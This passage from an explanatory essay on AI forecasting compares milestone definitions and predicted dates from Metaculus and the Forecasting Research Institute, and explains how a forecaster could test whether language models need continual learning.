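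| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| The Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The dates in the first row combine the AI Futures Project's guess about the necessary horizon, taken here as three weeks to three months, with its estimate that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. They are not the project's own forecast. Astral Codex Ten warns that the horizon needed in real life may correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

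Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses lists of tests to define the AI milestones it asks about. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do well on Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, pass a version of the Turing test, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car. A forecaster who agrees with Brooks about robot hands therefore has a reason to give a later date for that question, even if they have no doubts about language models.

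The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition, which requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation where AI lags could therefore delay the date by years. The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Someone who held both median views would give a 40% chance of that by 2050 (80% × 50%).

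In 2026 the Institute also reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence that the experts' dates are too late, since people who are repeatedly surprised by short-term progress probably expect too little in the long term too. But it isn't conclusive, because an expert may be wrong about next year's benchmarks and still be right that some part of professional work will take decades, particularly if it depends on an ability that benchmarks don't test.

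Forecasters disagree about more than definitions. One who expects the trend in task length to continue for several years has little reason to think AI will need until 2050 to do most office work. A forecaster who still gives 2050 must expect the trend to slow, or think it measures something much narrower than professional ability. Slower growth in spending could also end the trend, even if AI lacks no mechanism that intelligence requires.

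### Turning a missing mechanism into a forecast

Forecasters can't use the claim that language models lack continual learning as an input to a model, even if it is true. Dwarkesh Patel came closer to a usable forecast in 2025. He thought continual learning was a major obstacle, and guessed that an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028, and learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. The tax forecast is easier to check because it is about a particular job.

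A forecaster could test the mechanism as well as the date by using a task on which people clearly improve with practice. Suppose skilled programmers new to a private program that no model has trained on make 40 repairs to it, and finish the last ten in half the time the first ten took. The forecaster might give a 70% chance that, at the end of 2028, no model with fixed weights will improve as much on equally hard repairs, even if it can keep notes.

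A model with fixed weights that matched the newcomers would refute the claim that a machine must change its weights to learn this job. If all such models failed, the forecast would be correct, but the cause would still be uncertain. The case for continual learning would be much stronger if one of them then succeeded once its developers let its weights change as it worked.
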